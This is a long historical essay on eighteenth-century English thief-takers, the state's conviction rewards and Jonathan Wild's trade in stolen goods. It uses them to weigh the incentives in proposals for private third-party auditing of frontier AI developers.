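# English thief-takers, the move to public police, and private AI auditing

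## How England prosecuted crime without police, and why AI auditing raises the comparison

A thief-taker was a private person in seventeenth- or eighteenth-century England who repeatedly caught or prosecuted thieves for money, though some also held office as constables. From 1692 to 1818 the English state paid large rewards to people who caught certain criminals and prosecuted them to conviction, and some thief-takers made a living partly from these rewards. Some also sold stolen goods back to their owners, protected thieves, or framed innocent men to collect the reward. Paid public police later took over their work. This history is relevant to AI because current proposals would have private bodies check whether the companies that build the most capable AI systems do so safely.

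### Constables, watchmen and justices

Around 1700 London had close to 600,000 people, roughly 50 percent more than fifty years earlier. According to London Lives, an online archive of records about ordinary Londoners, only about a fifth of the population lived in the small, wealthy parishes of the old City. The rest lived in sprawling suburbs, some of them poor and badly policed. Trials for felony, which covered serious crimes including most theft, rose at the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court, from about 337 a year in the late 1680s to 495 a year in the 1690s.

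Parishes, and in the City of London the wards, chose constables from among their householders. A constable served for a year without pay alongside his ordinary trade, and spent most of his time on duty executing warrants and answering reports of crime, according to Digital Panopticon, a research project on the lives of convicts. *Making Sense of English Law Enforcement in the Eighteenth Century* (Friedman, 1995) points out that a victim who wanted the constable to make a real effort to catch someone paid his expenses. Many householders disliked the duty enough to pay a substitute. By 1730, according to London Lives' *Policing*, four in ten constables in the City were hired men, and many of these kept the post for years.

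A statute of 1285 had obliged townspeople to take turns on the night watch, guarding the streets after dark. London householders still owed this service four centuries later, and stood guard with a staff from nine or ten in the evening until sunrise. In the richer parishes so many of them hired deputies that the watch had in effect become a paid force. Justices of the peace, lay magistrates who ranked above the constables and watchmen, heard complaints, issued warrants and sent suspects to jail. The City also kept a salaried Marshal with a handful of men, but few officers of any kind went looking for unknown thieves.

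### The victim as prosecutor

England had no public prosecutor either. Any Englishman could prosecute any crime, and in practice the victim usually did. The victim had to find out who had committed the crime and take the complaint to a justice, who could make the victim pledge money to guarantee appearing in court. A clerk then drew up the indictment. A grand jury of propertied men heard the victim and the prosecution's witnesses, but not the defendant, and decided whether the case deserved a trial. If it did, the victim told the story again to a trial jury.

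Many of these trials lasted less than half an hour, according to Digital Panopticon's *The Old Bailey Criminal Trial*. In *Understanding the Short History of Plea Bargaining*, Langbein explains that the court of the 1730s could finish a dozen or more in a day because neither side had a lawyer in ordinary cases. The verdict therefore depended largely on the sworn testimony of the accuser and his witnesses, and only the judge and the prisoner could question them.

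Prosecuting cost money at almost every step, as London Lives' *Prosecutors and Litigants* notes, and took days away from work. Friedman gives the accounts of one later prosecutor, James Bailey, who recovered his stolen horse and convicted the thief. Bailey spent £66 9s. 7d., at a time when a horse was worth between £10 and £50, and the court repaid him £38 8s. 6d. For scale, an artisan family spent about £40 in a year. A victim in 1700 could not have counted on any repayment, because Parliament did not give courts a general power to repay prosecutors until 1752. The successful prosecutor of a thief could hope at best to get his own goods back, whereas a plaintiff who won a civil suit collected damages.

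A successful prosecution might also lead to the defendant's hanging. Capital felonies carried the death penalty, but for many of them a convict could escape it by claiming "benefit of clergy". This began as a privilege of clerics, but by 1700 it covered anyone who could read, and after 1706 it covered everyone. Convicts who claimed it were often branded on the thumb and released. Parliament had removed the benefit from a growing list of offences, for which a judge could pronounce only a death sentence. These included highway robbery, burglary and, from 1699, shoplifting goods worth five shillings or more.

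Juries could get round this. Instead of a full conviction, meaning guilty as charged, they could return a partial verdict, meaning guilty of a lesser offence that did not carry death. They might leave out the fact that a burglar had broken in, or value the goods just below the sum that made the theft capital. Friedman repeats the case of lace worth more than £100 in the indictment, which a jury valued at thirty-nine shillings because forty would have made the thief liable to hang. Clayton and Shoemaker (2022), in *Blood Money and the Bloody Code*, counted 22,608 people whom Old Bailey juries found guilty of theft between 1720 and 1790, and 38 per cent of them were convicted of a lesser offence. The state paid its rewards only on a full conviction.

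Even defendants convicted as charged often escaped hanging, since the Crown pardoned about 60 per cent of the people condemned to death at the Old Bailey in the eighteenth century. Friedman combines the conviction and execution rates for a sample of court records from 1660 to 1800. Fewer than 40 per cent of defendants on capital property charges were convicted as charged, and about 40 per cent of people convicted of capital crimes were hanged, so fewer than 16 per cent of those accused were hanged.

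A victim could not know in advance whether prosecuting a thief would lead to his execution. Clayton and Shoemaker report that people stayed away from court partly because they did not want to be responsible for a death, especially a young person's. Victims also feared revenge or came under pressure from neighbours to settle, and often they could not find the culprit. The law required victims of felony to prosecute, but only a small proportion of the crimes that people recorded in diaries and letters led to a prosecution.

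Some victims instead agreed not to prosecute in exchange for money or the return of their goods. This was called compounding, and it was illegal for felonies. Friedman defends the practice. He conjectures that the hope of payment gave victims a reason to prosecute that the law otherwise failed to provide, and that the payment in effect fined the thief. The evidence is thin. In one study of Essex, only 28 of 227 prosecutors whom justices had bound to appear failed to bring an indictment. This suggests that few cases ended in a deal at that stage, but the count misses any bargains struck before a case reached a justice. If Friedman is even partly right, private money influenced criminal justice before the state offered any large reward.

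### The thief-taker and his three payers

A victim who did not know who the thief was could turn to a thief-taker, who was acquainted with thieves. London Lives counts about thirty to forty thief-takers in London in the 1690s and early 1700s, several of whom were also constables or informers for the societies that prosecuted vice. A thief-taker had three possible sources of income.

The state paid the thief-taker for convictions, under a series of statutes beginning with the *Apprehension of Highwaymen Act 1692*. Victims paid him fees for recovering their goods, usually with no questions asked and no prosecution. Thieves could also pay him, in cash or services, to leave them alone. Clayton and Shoemaker stress that the state's money strengthened his hold over thieves, because the prospect of a large reward made his threats of arrest much more credible. Thief-takers often carried out these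 threats.

The state, the victim and the thief were all paying for the same knowledge of who had stolen what and where to find him, but they wanted it used in incompatible ways. The state wanted the thief tried on the full charge, the victim wanted his watch back, and the thief wanted to stay free. A thief-taker could serve each in turn, taking a fee for returning a burglar's loot one month and a reward for catching the burglar the next. The authorities knew the trade was corrupt but tolerated it because thief-takers did catch serious criminals.

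Anyone who blames an abuse on private pay has to say who paid, because different payments tempt an enforcer towards different errors. The two errors are wrongful findings, which condemn the innocent, and missed violations, which let the guilty go. A reward for convictions tempts him towards wrongful findings, because he collects it whether or not the convict is guilty. Fees from victims and hush money from thieves tempt him towards missed violations.

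### Four tasks inside "enforcement"

It also helps to say which part of enforcement was private, since the word covers at least four tasks:

- Detecting, which here includes catching the offender and bringing the evidence to court. In 1700 this was mostly private work. Victims did it, or thief-takers did it for them, with some help from constables and the watch.
- Judging. This was public. Grand juries, trial juries and judges decided guilt, and the reward statutes gave them no share in a conviction.
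- Punishing. Judges passed sentence and the Crown granted pardons. Merchants shipped convicts to the colonies, from 1718 with a government subsidy of £3 a head, but they did not choose whom to ship.
- Setting the rule. Parliament did this, though private interests pressed it: London shopkeepers lobbied for the shoplifting act of 1699.

Victims sometimes did part of the courts' work. A victim who compounded a felony, agreeing not to prosecute in return for payment, in effect judged and fined the thief without a court. One who charged simple theft instead of burglary ruled out hanging before a jury sat. Still, even the most corrupt thief-taker could collect a reward only after a jury convicted. The English case is therefore much stronger evidence about private detection that fed public courts than about private judgment.

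### What an AI audit is

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes what a full audit of a frontier AI developer would involve. A frontier developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models no more than about a year behind the best in existence, or that substantially extends what such models can do. In a third-party audit, an outside body verifies the company's claims about safety and security and measures its systems and practices against relevant standards. To do this, the auditors would examine confidential material, such as training processes and governance records, and interview staff. The audit would cover risks including criminal misuse of a model, unintended harmful behaviour, and theft of the model itself.

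Brundage and colleagues write that auditing in this full sense did not yet exist in December 2025. Most outside evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user. Companies took part voluntarily, and evaluators depended on the companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding. Brundage and colleagues want a future system that is "predominantly private in execution but publicly overseen". They argue that governments struggle to hire and keep experts and adapt too slowly to new models, and that private auditing also keeps power over AI from collecting in one place. The state would set minimum standards for auditors, accredit or supervise them, and penalise negligent or misleading audits. Under other plans, the government would license private verifiers to assess developers against a public standard, or pay a bounty to whoever exposes a violation.

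Of the four tasks, these proposals leave rules and penalties largely in public hands and make detection private, much as London did in 1700. They differ from the English arrangement in judging, because an auditor who concludes that a company meets the standard has both gathered the evidence and delivered something close to a verdict. They also differ in pay. In a developer-pays audit, the company being examined chooses and pays the auditor, so the auditor's incentives look more like those created by the thief's money than by the state's reward.

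### The question in two parts

The order of events cannot show whether private pay caused the thief-takers' abuses or the change to public police. Trials without lawyers made perjury easier, and the men who caught thieves were weakly supervised, so the same payments might have done less harm under better courts. The change to public police also has rival explanations. Clayton and Shoemaker argue that rewards helped bring it about, partly by involving the state in paying for arrests and prosecutions. Friedman agrees that discontent with the private system drove the change but doubts that the discontent was justified. He points to homicide indictments in the urban parishes of Surrey, which fell from 8.1 per 100,000 residents in 1660–79 to 0.9 in 1780–1802, before London had its full-scale police force. Indictments may not track actual killings, and homicide is a poor measure of the work of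 men who chased robbers and burglars, but the figures still give reason not to simply assume that private enforcement was collapsing.

The other part is whether the answer applies to AI. That depends on whether the payments that did the damage in London resemble those AI auditors would receive, and on whether anything like a jury would review an auditor's finding before it had consequences.

There is no clean break between "before" and "after" in this history, and 1750 is at best a loose boundary. The magistrate Henry Fielding began paying retainers to a group of thief-catchers at Bow Street in 1749, and the government let an extra London reward of £100 lapse in 1752. Clayton and Shoemaker's work in the Treasury records shows that the state went on paying the ordinary £40 rewards until 1818, although Friedman writes that it had largely abandoned rewards by the early 1750s. Fielding's men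 themselves lived largely on rewards and victims' fees. London Lives dates the end of the independent thief-taker to 1792, when an act of Parliament put constables on salaries.

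## The conviction rewards of 1692 to 1818

In 1692 Parliament concluded that the roads of England were full of robbers partly because nobody had enough reason to catch them. From 25 March 1693 it offered £40 to anyone who caught a highway robber and prosecuted him until a jury convicted him. Claimants did not have to be victims themselves, so the government no longer had to depend on victims, who might refuse to prosecute.

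Under *An Act for encourageing the apprehending of Highway Men*, published by British History Online, the trial judge certified who had caught the robber, and the county sheriff then had a month to pay the reward. The sheriff could reclaim the money from the Crown, but if he failed to pay, he owed the captors double, plus three times their legal costs. The captors also kept the robber's horse, weapons and cash, unless he had stolen them from someone else. If a robber killed a pursuer, the pursuer's heirs received £40. A robber still at large could win a pardon for all his robberies by informing on two others, provided juries convicted both.

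Parliament later offered the same £40 for other offenders: in 1695 for people who counterfeited coins or clipped metal from their edges, in 1706 for burglars and for housebreakers, who broke in by day, and in 1743 for convicts who came back early from transportation. From 1741 it paid £10 for the conviction of a sheep or cattle thief. An act of 1699 added a reward in kind, the "Tyburn ticket", for anyone who secured the conviction of a burglar, housebreaker or horse thief. The ticket excused its holder from serving as a local officer, and it had a cash value because he could transfer it.

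The largest reward came from the Crown. In January 1720 George I promised £100 for each person convicted of street or highway robbery in London and Westminster or within five miles of them. Under *A Proclamation*, printed in The London Gazette, the government's official newspaper, this was added to the statutory reward, and an accomplice who turned in his fellows could receive both the money and a pardon. Each proclamation ran for a limited time, but the Crown kept issuing new ones. One that the Gazette reprinted in the winter of 1749–50 covered murder as well as violent robbery. Clayton and Shoemaker find that the £100 was available for most of the period from 1720 to June 1752, with three gaps.

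Convicting a London highway robber therefore usually earned £140, or three and a half years of an artisan family's expenses at about £40 a year. Few people received that much, because judges split each reward among several claimants. The median share was £8 of a £100 reward and £3 15s. of a £40 one. Together, those two shares would still have covered more than a quarter of an artisan family's yearly expenses.

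### Spending before and after 1752

Clayton and Shoemaker used Treasury payment records to trace 2,251 rewards of £40 or £100 and identify 588 people who received a share. They counted the £40 rewards in three five-year periods that contemporaries experienced as crime waves: 1727–31, 1748–52 and 1780–84. They compared the payments with the published reports of 75,742 theft trials at the Old Bailey between 1720 and 1828, and with 275 prosecutions from 1748–52 on the Western Circuit, where travelling judges tried serious crime in six south-western counties.

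Payment after a full conviction was close to automatic, and nobody had to petition for it. Sheriffs paid the £40 for 94.7 per cent of the defendants whom Old Bailey juries fully convicted of highway robbery, burglary or housebreaking, and for 251 out of 257 on the Western Circuit. Some of the missing payments may have been in records that no longer survive. A man deciding whether to chase a burglar might doubt that he could catch him or persuade a jury, but he had little reason to doubt that the state would pay.

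London Lives attributes the end of the £100 proclamations to a fear that such large sums encouraged perjury. The statutory rewards grew, although Friedman thought they had largely ended at about the same time. Clayton and Shoemaker count an average of 116.5 rewards a year across England in the two earlier periods and 299.6 a year in 1780–84. A parliamentary committee reported in 1817 that the state had spent an average of almost £9,280 a year on rewards between 1775 and 1816. Spending peaked at £16,490 in 1784 and was still above £12,000 a year in 1811–16.

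Average yearly spending in 1775–1816, which included quiet years as well as crime waves, was higher than the earlier spending even with the £100 rewards added. The £40 rewards, at 116.5 a year, had cost about £4,660 annually. The 119 London rewards of £100 between 1748 and June 1752 had cost £11,900, or roughly £2,600 a year. The claim that England tried rewards, saw them fail and dropped them in the 1750s is off by more than sixty years.

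### How judges divided a reward

The Treasury told judges to divide the money in public at the end of each court session. In practice, a busy judge often signed a list from the clerk, who often relied on an agreement among the prosecutors. In London, the number of recipients ranged from two to seventeen, with a median of seven.

The trial of Richard Smith in 1730 shows how this worked. Smith had robbed Thomas Dickenson of a hat, a wig, a pair of scissors and a sheath, and Dickenson was seriously wounded in the attack. John Wills, one of the gang, turned king's evidence, testifying against his companions in return for immunity. He named Smith to a constable, John Cauthery, who also arrested two other men and recovered the stolen goods. Dickenson came forward after reading in the news that suspects were in custody, and identified his property. The jury convicted Smith and acquitted the other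 two. Ten men then shared £140, according to Clayton and Shoemaker's reconstruction from the court's records. The last line of the table is what remains after the seven shares they list.

| Recipient | Part in the case | From the £100 | From the £40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John Cauthery | Constable who made arrests and recovered the goods | £35 | £15 | £50 |
| John Wills | Accomplice who named Smith | £23 | £7 | £30 |
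| Nicholas Tutton | Testified that Wills and the prisoners had been together before the robbery | £12 | £4 | £16 |
| Thomas Dickenson | Victim | £8 | £4 | £12 |
| Peter Levett | Took a pistol and powder from Smith's pocket | £6 | £2 | £8 |
| John Forster | Testified that he had heard Smith confess to the justice | £4 | £1 | £5 |
| Henry Rogers | Confirmed the evidence about the pistol | £3 | £2 | £5 |
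| Three others | No recorded testimony | £9 | £5 | £14 |

The constable made more than an artisan family spent in a year. A confessed robber received the second-largest share, £30, and his life was spared, while the wounded victim received the fourth-largest. A victim who did more could earn more. In 1729, two robbers tied up John Stout and threw him into a ditch. He freed himself, chased them and raised the alarm. He received £60 of the £200 that the Crown paid for the pair, and the constable in his case, who had only taken the prisoners to jail, received £10. Judges seem to have rewarded people roughly for their effort, as a government hoping to encourage effort would want.

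Both rewards depended on a conviction, so nobody would have received anything if the jury had acquitted Smith. Most of the evidence against him, including the report of his confession, came from men who stood to gain from a guilty verdict. It may still have been true, and the pistol and the stolen goods were fairly solid evidence. But a jury would have had difficulty telling this case from one where such men had agreed on a story, as the McDaniel gang later did to frame defendants.

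### Who collected the money

The lists of recipients are most complete for 1728–33, when they survive for 28 of 48 Old Bailey sessions. They name 485 people, and 91.5 per cent of them appear in only one session. Of the 41 who appear more than once, 30 appear in two sessions, and nobody appears in more than seven. Nearly all the recipients were men. Clayton and Shoemaker could establish the roles of 255 recipients, and four in five of these were victims or ordinary witnesses, such as passers-by who had answered a cry of "stop thief". The rest were accomplices or parish officers.

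Most recipients were robbery victims or chance witnesses who collected a reward only once, so they were not thief-takers in any useful sense. Clayton and Shoemaker conclude that historians have focused too much on the corrupt few and have missed how the rewards affected everyone else.

The 91.5 per cent figure is uncertain because the lists for 20 of the 48 sessions are missing. Some people who appear to have claimed only once may have collected again in those sessions. Clayton and Shoemaker think the pattern is too strong for new records to overturn. They also point to an error in the other direction, since two men with the same name would look like one repeat claimant.

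A more serious limitation is that the figure counts people and not rewards. A man who takes part in ten cases counts once, and so does each of the ten victims in those cases. The two measures can differ widely. In the much thinner lists for 1749–51, thief-takers and Bow Street runners made up only 12 of 74 recipients but shared in 5 of the 11 rewards. Eleven rewards are too few for a precise estimate, but they show that a small group could be involved in a large share of cases. The group was also growing by then, as the proportion of recipients who appeared in more than one session had risen from 8.4 per cent in 1728–33 to 17.3 per cent.

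The same £40 was on offer outside London, in Devon and Somerset, but Clayton and Shoemaker found no evidence of thief-takers anywhere on the Western Circuit, where few names recur from case to case. They suggest that crime there was too scattered to support the occupation. So the statutory reward alone did not produce professional thief-takers. London was also a large city with plenty of robbers, where for thirty years the Crown usually added another £100.

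### Whether rewards brought more prosecutions

The gaps between the £100 proclamations allow a rough test of the reward's effect. Clayton and Shoemaker compared the number of people tried for highway robbery at the Old Bailey while a proclamation was in force with the number in the periods before and after. The number was more than two-thirds higher when the £100 was on offer. The exception was the second half of 1750, when the reward had lapsed but London was in a panic over crimes by soldiers back from the war.

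That exception points to the test's main problem, which is that the Crown issued proclamations when it believed robbery was increasing. If it was right, the extra robberies would have produced extra trials even if the £100 had influenced nobody. The two-thirds figure therefore probably overstates the reward's effect, unless the reward also deterred robbers, in which case the trials would understate it. Separating the reward's effect from that of rising robbery would require knowing how many robberies took place, but no such count exists, and Clayton and Shoemaker say the true level of crime is unknowable.

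They offer three other comparisons, and each has the same gap in it.

- Highway robbery and burglary, which paid, came to trial far more often than pickpocketing, shoplifting and robbery away from a highway, although Londoners thought all of these rife. But perhaps there were simply more highway robberies and burglaries, or victims found them harder to ignore. Housebreaking also paid £40 and does not fit the pattern.
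- In 1748–52 highway robbery accounted for 79.7 per cent of the London rewards for the three main offences (highway robbery, burglary and housebreaking), against 51.6 per cent on the Western Circuit, where there was no extra £100. London may also have had more street robbers.
- Parliament abolished the statutory rewards in 1818. Over the next ten years the three main offences fell from 10.5 to 6.8 per cent of all Old Bailey trials.

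After the state permanently withdrew the rewards in 1818, the three offences made up a smaller share of trials, although the number of trials for them rose slightly. Their share fell because trials of every kind multiplied after the Napoleonic wars ended in 1815, and the total must have grown by more than half to produce these percentages. The Act that ended the rewards was also meant to make it easier to prosecute people accused of felony, according to its official title as printed in The Gazette. If cheaper prosecution brought more ordinary thefts to court, the rewarded offences' share would have fallen even if people pursued robbers as hard as before.

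Taken together, the comparisons still favour the view that rewards raised the number of prosecutions. Each comparison has a different rival explanation, but the rewards would account for all of them. The comparisons cannot show how large the effect was or whether it was good. An extra defendant might have been a robber whose victim would otherwise have let him go, a petty thief whose accuser had exaggerated the violence to turn a theft into a highway robbery, or an innocent man, and a count of trials does not distinguish between them.

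### Full convictions

Verdicts are more direct evidence of how witnesses behaved, since the reward was paid only on a full conviction. Between 1720 and 1751 Old Bailey juries fully convicted 52.8 per cent of people accused of highway robbery, compared with an average of 32.6 per cent for all offences. When partial verdicts are included, however, juries did not convict unusually often in rewarded cases. They seem to have been about as sceptical as usual about whether the prisoner had done anything, but more willing to find him guilty of the whole charge.

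Clayton and Shoemaker attribute this to prosecutors and witnesses pressing harder when they stood to be paid. People who worked in the courts thought so too. In a highway robbery trial of the 1780s, the judge complained that a runner had strained his evidence by swearing that the prisoner tried to escape, which other witnesses disproved. The Bow Street officer John Townsend told a parliamentary committee in 1816 that officers were "dangerous creatures" who could tip an evenly balanced case towards conviction, and that they had a financial reason to do so.

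Money does not explain all of the twenty-point gap. Jurors regarded highway robbery as a graver crime than most theft and may have been more willing to see a robber hang. Figures from the Western Circuit give this explanation some support. Juries there fully convicted 52.3 per cent of highway robbery defendants in 1748–52, almost exactly the London rate, although only £40 was at stake. Burglary and housebreaking in the same counties also carried a £40 reward, yet only a quarter of the guilty verdicts for them were full convictions, compared with 44.8 per cent in London. If £40 were enough to shift verdicts wherever the state offered it, western juries should have fully convicted more burglars. The reward may have mattered most when experienced men prepared the case, and such men worked in London.

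For highway robbery, burglary and housebreaking, a full conviction also meant a mandatory death sentence. Between 1783 and 1787 London hanged 231 people for these three offences, more than two-thirds of all those it executed. The rewards were only one cause of these hangings. In 1782 the Home Secretary had decided to refuse pardons to robbers and burglars who used great cruelty, and the American war had closed off the main destination for transported convicts. But the public could see witnesses collecting money for sending men to the gallows, and began to call the rewards "blood money". One witness described drinkers in a public house taunting a watchman by saying he would get a suit of clothes out of a burglar's conviction.

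Defence lawyers began using the taunt in court. In a housebreaking case of 1785, the barrister William Garrow asked a thief-taker, "What is the price of the blood of these men, if they are convicted?" The jury acquitted the accused. When the MP Henry Grey Bennet moved to repeal the rewards in 1818, he told the Commons that officers and witnesses were frequently asked first what they would gain by a conviction. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, Bennet said that plainly guilty people went free as a result, because witnesses would not come forward to have their characters attacked. He was arguing for repeal and gave no figures. If he was right, the reward helped the prosecution in some cases and ruined it in others, which may partly explain why overall conviction rates for these offences were unremarkable.

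### Effort followed the money

A thief-taker who lived by rewards had to choose whom to chase. In 1735 William Kirk, an alleged thief-catcher, told the Old Bailey that he had suggested arresting a housebreaker known as Long Will. Kirk said that Brogden Poplet, whom the records call a "thief-catching bailiff", replied that "it was not worth his while, for there was but forty Pound".

This report is secondhand, and somebody arrested Long Will anyway, but it is believable. The reward for convicting a housebreaker was £40, divided among perhaps seven people, while the reward for a street robber was usually £140. Clayton and Shoemaker also note that all but one of the 41 repeat recipients of 1728–33 shared in at least one £100 reward. That is weaker support than it seems, because most of the surviving lists of names are for £100 rewards.

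The rewards also gave officers a reason to delay arresting young offenders, since the state paid nothing for a boy who picked pockets but £40 if he later became a burglar and was convicted. Bennet told the Commons that young offenders roamed at large, moving from one grade of crime to the next, until they were "worth their weight", the trade's expression for £40. It is hard to say how often officers deliberately held back, and some of what Bennet described may have been ordinary neglect of crimes that nobody paid them to pursue. Either way, the conviction reward led to missed violations as well as wrongful findings, even though the thief paid no bribe.

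Officers also pursued small payments if they were easy enough to collect. Hansard's *Police of the Metropolis* reports evidence from 1817 that officers routinely swore that people were vagrants, for which Parliament paid 10 shillings a head. Some of them wondered whether this was a better living than catching felons. In the same debate, the MP Butterworth described officers who had paid a barrister to prosecute people over a street squabble because convictions would bring £80.

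Payments to officers had some influence on the courts too, although magistrates took no share of the money. By the early nineteenth century officers also lived partly on a share of offenders' fines. *Trading in Police Services* (Radzinowicz, 1953) cites the evidence of John Harriott, a magistrate at the Thames police office, which dealt with crime on the river. Harriott told the committee of 1816 that magistrates sometimes fined a man they might otherwise have sent to prison, because the officer who had caught him would get nothing if he were imprisoned.

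## Jonathan Wild, who sold stolen goods back to their owners and thieves to the courts

Jonathan Wild, a buckle-maker from Wolverhampton, became the best-known thief-taker in London. From about 1714 until his arrest in 1725, he caught thieves and shared in the rewards for convicting them. He also ran an office where people could pay to get their stolen property back. London Lives judges that returning stolen property was almost certainly the larger business, though nobody can count the goods he handled.

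Much of what people believe about Wild comes from satires that are not evidence of what he did. He is the model for Peachum, who manages thieves and turns them in for money, in John Gay's *The Beggar's Opera* (1728). Henry Fielding, who later became the Bow Street magistrate, used Wild in the novel *Jonathan Wild* (1743) to mock the politician Robert Walpole.

The biographies of 1725 are not much more reliable. H. D., a former justice's clerk, wrote in the preface to one of them that he had gathered it mostly from Wild's own stories, so some of the worst details came from Wild himself, who was boastful. Another, *Life of Jonathan Wild*, promised material from Wild's private journals, and cataloguers list Daniel Defoe only as its attributed author.

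The fullest early account is in *Lives of Remarkable Criminals*, a near-contemporary collection that Hayward later edited. Its author lived near some of the events and saw Wild in custody, but he liked a good story and cannot have remembered all the dialogue he prints. The Complete Newgate Calendar's *Jonathan Wild*, a later compilation, tells much of the story in similar words, so it only weakly confirms the earlier account. Court records support the outline but not most of the anecdotes.

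### Charles Hitchen's office

Wild learned part of the trade from Charles Hitchen, who in 1712 paid £700 for the office of Under City Marshal. The post paid about £60 a year, plus allowances and fees, so a buyer had reason to look for other income.

Hitchen threatened brothel keepers with prosecution unless they paid him, and he forced pickpockets to bring him what they stole. London Lives finds no record of him as a prosecutor at the Old Bailey or at Bridewell, a jail for petty offenders, and concludes that he preferred to leave thieves free and exploit them. His absence from the records could also mean that he was idle, but several merchants complained that he had demanded large sums for returning their pocket-books. The City's aldermen suspended him in 1713, though he kept a constable's powers, and reinstated him the next year.

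Hitchen hired Wild as his assistant in 1713. Wild later described the work in a pamphlet, which the Newgate Calendar quotes. In his account, a biscuit-baker lost a pocket-book containing a £100 Exchequer bill, a government note that anyone could cash. Hitchen bought it from a pickpocket for four or five guineas (a guinea was worth about 21 shillings). When the baker offered £10 for its return, Hitchen told him to offer more. The baker came back with £40, and Hitchen said he was too late. Wild wrote this to ruin a rival, so it is poor evidence about the baker, but it is better evidence of how the trade worked because Wild was in it himself.

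Hitchen held a salaried public office and still ran it for private profit, so a public post was not enough to keep him honest. But his case is less damaging to public police than it may look, because the City had sold him the job and he treated it as an investment.

### From the thief to the owner

Wild was working on his own by 1714. Thieves needed a middleman because Parliament had made it dangerous to buy stolen goods. The *Benefit of Clergy, etc. Act 1691* treated buyers as accessories to the crime, and statutes of 1702 and 1706 made it easier to prosecute them for felony. The remaining buyers kept most of the profit. Wild sold the goods back to their owners instead, so he could offer thieves about as much as these buyers paid, at less risk.

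*Lives* and the Newgate Calendar describe the system in its mature form:

1. After a robbery, the thieves told Wild what they had taken and from whom. He had them leave the goods at a place he named. Until his last two years or so he avoided handling the goods himself.
2. The owner came to Wild's office and paid a crown, or five shillings, for advice. Wild wrote down the time and place of the theft, the missing goods, any suspects and the reward on offer.
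3. When the owner returned a few days later, Wild reported that the thief was holding out for more.
4. Once they had agreed a price, the owner gave the money to a porter, who exchanged it for the goods at a street corner. Sometimes a stranger overtook the owner in the street with the parcel and a note of the price. Nobody asked questions.
5. Wild refused to name a fee for himself but accepted presents. He also took a cut of what the thief received.

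A silk dealer who had lost a piece of damask meant for a duke's birthday suit offered Wild thirty guineas to find it at once. Wild left the room, came back and told him to go home. On the way, a stranger handed him the parcel for twenty guineas. The dealer offered Wild the ten he had saved, and Wild took five. *Lives* reports this story as personally known to its writer. The dealer paid twenty-five guineas in all but saw only five of them go to Wild.

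Wild often already knew the answers to his questions. When he did not, he learned from the owner's list what the thief should have had. According to the Newgate Calendar, thieves seldom dared to hide anything from him.

### Power over thieves

A thief who brought stolen goods to Wild also gave him the information needed to hang the thief. If the thief sold elsewhere, complained about his share or threatened to talk, Wild first warned him to reform. Then Wild had one of his own people inform against the thief, or waited for the next victim to come to the office and went after the thief himself. Wild shared in the reward, and other thieves saw what happened to those who defied him.

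Each of Wild's sources of income strengthened the others. The owners' money gave thieves a reason to deal with him, and the thieves' information let him find property and suspects quickly. The convictions frightened more thieves into using his office and persuaded victims and magistrates that he was on the side of the law.

Wild had the firmest hold over convicts who had returned early from transportation to America, a felony under the Transportation Act of 1718. He needed to prove only the man's identity and original sentence. As a convicted felon, the man could not testify against Wild in court.

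Wild also sold protection. The Newgate Calendar tells of Arnold Powel, a burglar who refused to pay him and then won an acquittal. Wild got another of Powel's victims, a Mr Eastlick, to prosecute, and Powel agreed to pay. Wild then told Eastlick that the case would not be heard in the first two days of the session, and had Powel called while Eastlick was away. With no accuser present, the court discharged Powel on that charge and ordered Eastlick to forfeit the money he had pledged to guarantee his appearance. Eastlick complained, and the judges reprimanded Wild but did not punish him. Powel was hanged in March 1717 on another indictment. If the story is true, Wild used a victim's prosecution to get money from the defendant and then arranged for it to fail.

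Wild's relations with Joseph Blake, a robber known as "Blueskin", ended worse. While Blake was in jail, Wild paid to have his wounds treated and allowed him 3s. 6d. a week, or about £9 a year. Executed Today's *1723*, a blog post about four men hanged that year, adds that Blake gave the evidence that convicted his accomplices, and that Wild made hundreds of pounds in rewards. In 1724 Wild had Blake arrested for burglary. Blake demanded that Wild get him transported instead of hanged. When Wild said he could not, Blake cut Wild's throat with a penknife outside the courtroom, but Wild survived. Blake had been sure that Wild could obtain a pardon, and thieves who believed this had good reason to obey Wild, whether or not it was true.

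### Selling action and inaction

Someone in Wild's position could earn more by leaving a good thief at work than by arresting him at once. Suppose a thief-taker would get £15 of the £40 reward for a burglar, which was the constable's share in the Richard Smith case, and the jury has an even chance of convicting in full. An arrest is then worth £7 10s. to him on average. If he also keeps £5 each time he returns the burglar's loot, a figure invented for this example because Wild's usual cut is unknown, two burglaries bring him £10. He can still make the arrest afterwards, because the reward does not expire, so he does best to wait until the burglar stops cooperating or somebody else is about to catch him.

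A larger reward changes this in two ways. The constable in Smith's case received another £35 from the Crown's £100, and adding that makes an arrest worth £25. The thief-taker now risks losing more by waiting, because a rival might get to the robber first, so the larger reward leads to some arrests. But it also raises the price of protection from arrest, because a robber who wants to stay free must now be worth more than £25 to the thief-taker in future loot or hush money.

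An enforcer who decides alone whether to act on what he knows can be paid either to act or not to act. The state paid Wild for arrests, while owners and thieves paid him not to make them. Magistrates could see the thieves he delivered but had no list of those he had left alone. Hitchen could do the same from a public office, because offenders could pay him too and nobody checked which cases he dropped.

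### The clause of 1718

It was already illegal for a victim to compound a felony, but that law was hard to apply to a middleman who could claim he had never met the thief, touched the goods or asked for money.

Sir William Thomson, the Recorder of London (the City's chief judge), had Parliament close the gap with a clause in the Transportation Act of 1718. The clause made it a felony to take a reward for restoring stolen goods without prosecuting the thief. The offender faced the same penalty as the thief, so he could hang if the theft was a capital crime. Londoners called the clause "Jonathan Wild's Act". According to *Lives*, its sponsor personally warned Wild to stop.

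Both accounts agree that Wild's business survived, and he escaped conviction under the clause for seven years. The *Newgate Calendar* describes a pause and then more caution, with owners placing newspaper advertisements that asked finders to bring the goods to Wild. *Lives* has him carrying on more openly than before.

Like the rest of English criminal law, the clause was weak because it depended on somebody to prosecute. The obvious witnesses were the owners, who had little reason to come forward because they had just got their property back at what they thought was a low price. Thieves had even less reason, and many of them could not testify. Although Parliament aimed the Act at Wild, it also strengthened his hold over his thieves by making it an offence to return early from transportation.

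Wild may have protected himself by catching more people. *Lives* reports that he doubled his efforts after the Act, and London Lives finds that he testified most often between 1719 and 1723. Both findings fit this explanation, but the £100 reward that began in January 1720 would also have led him to catch more people.

### Why officials tolerated him

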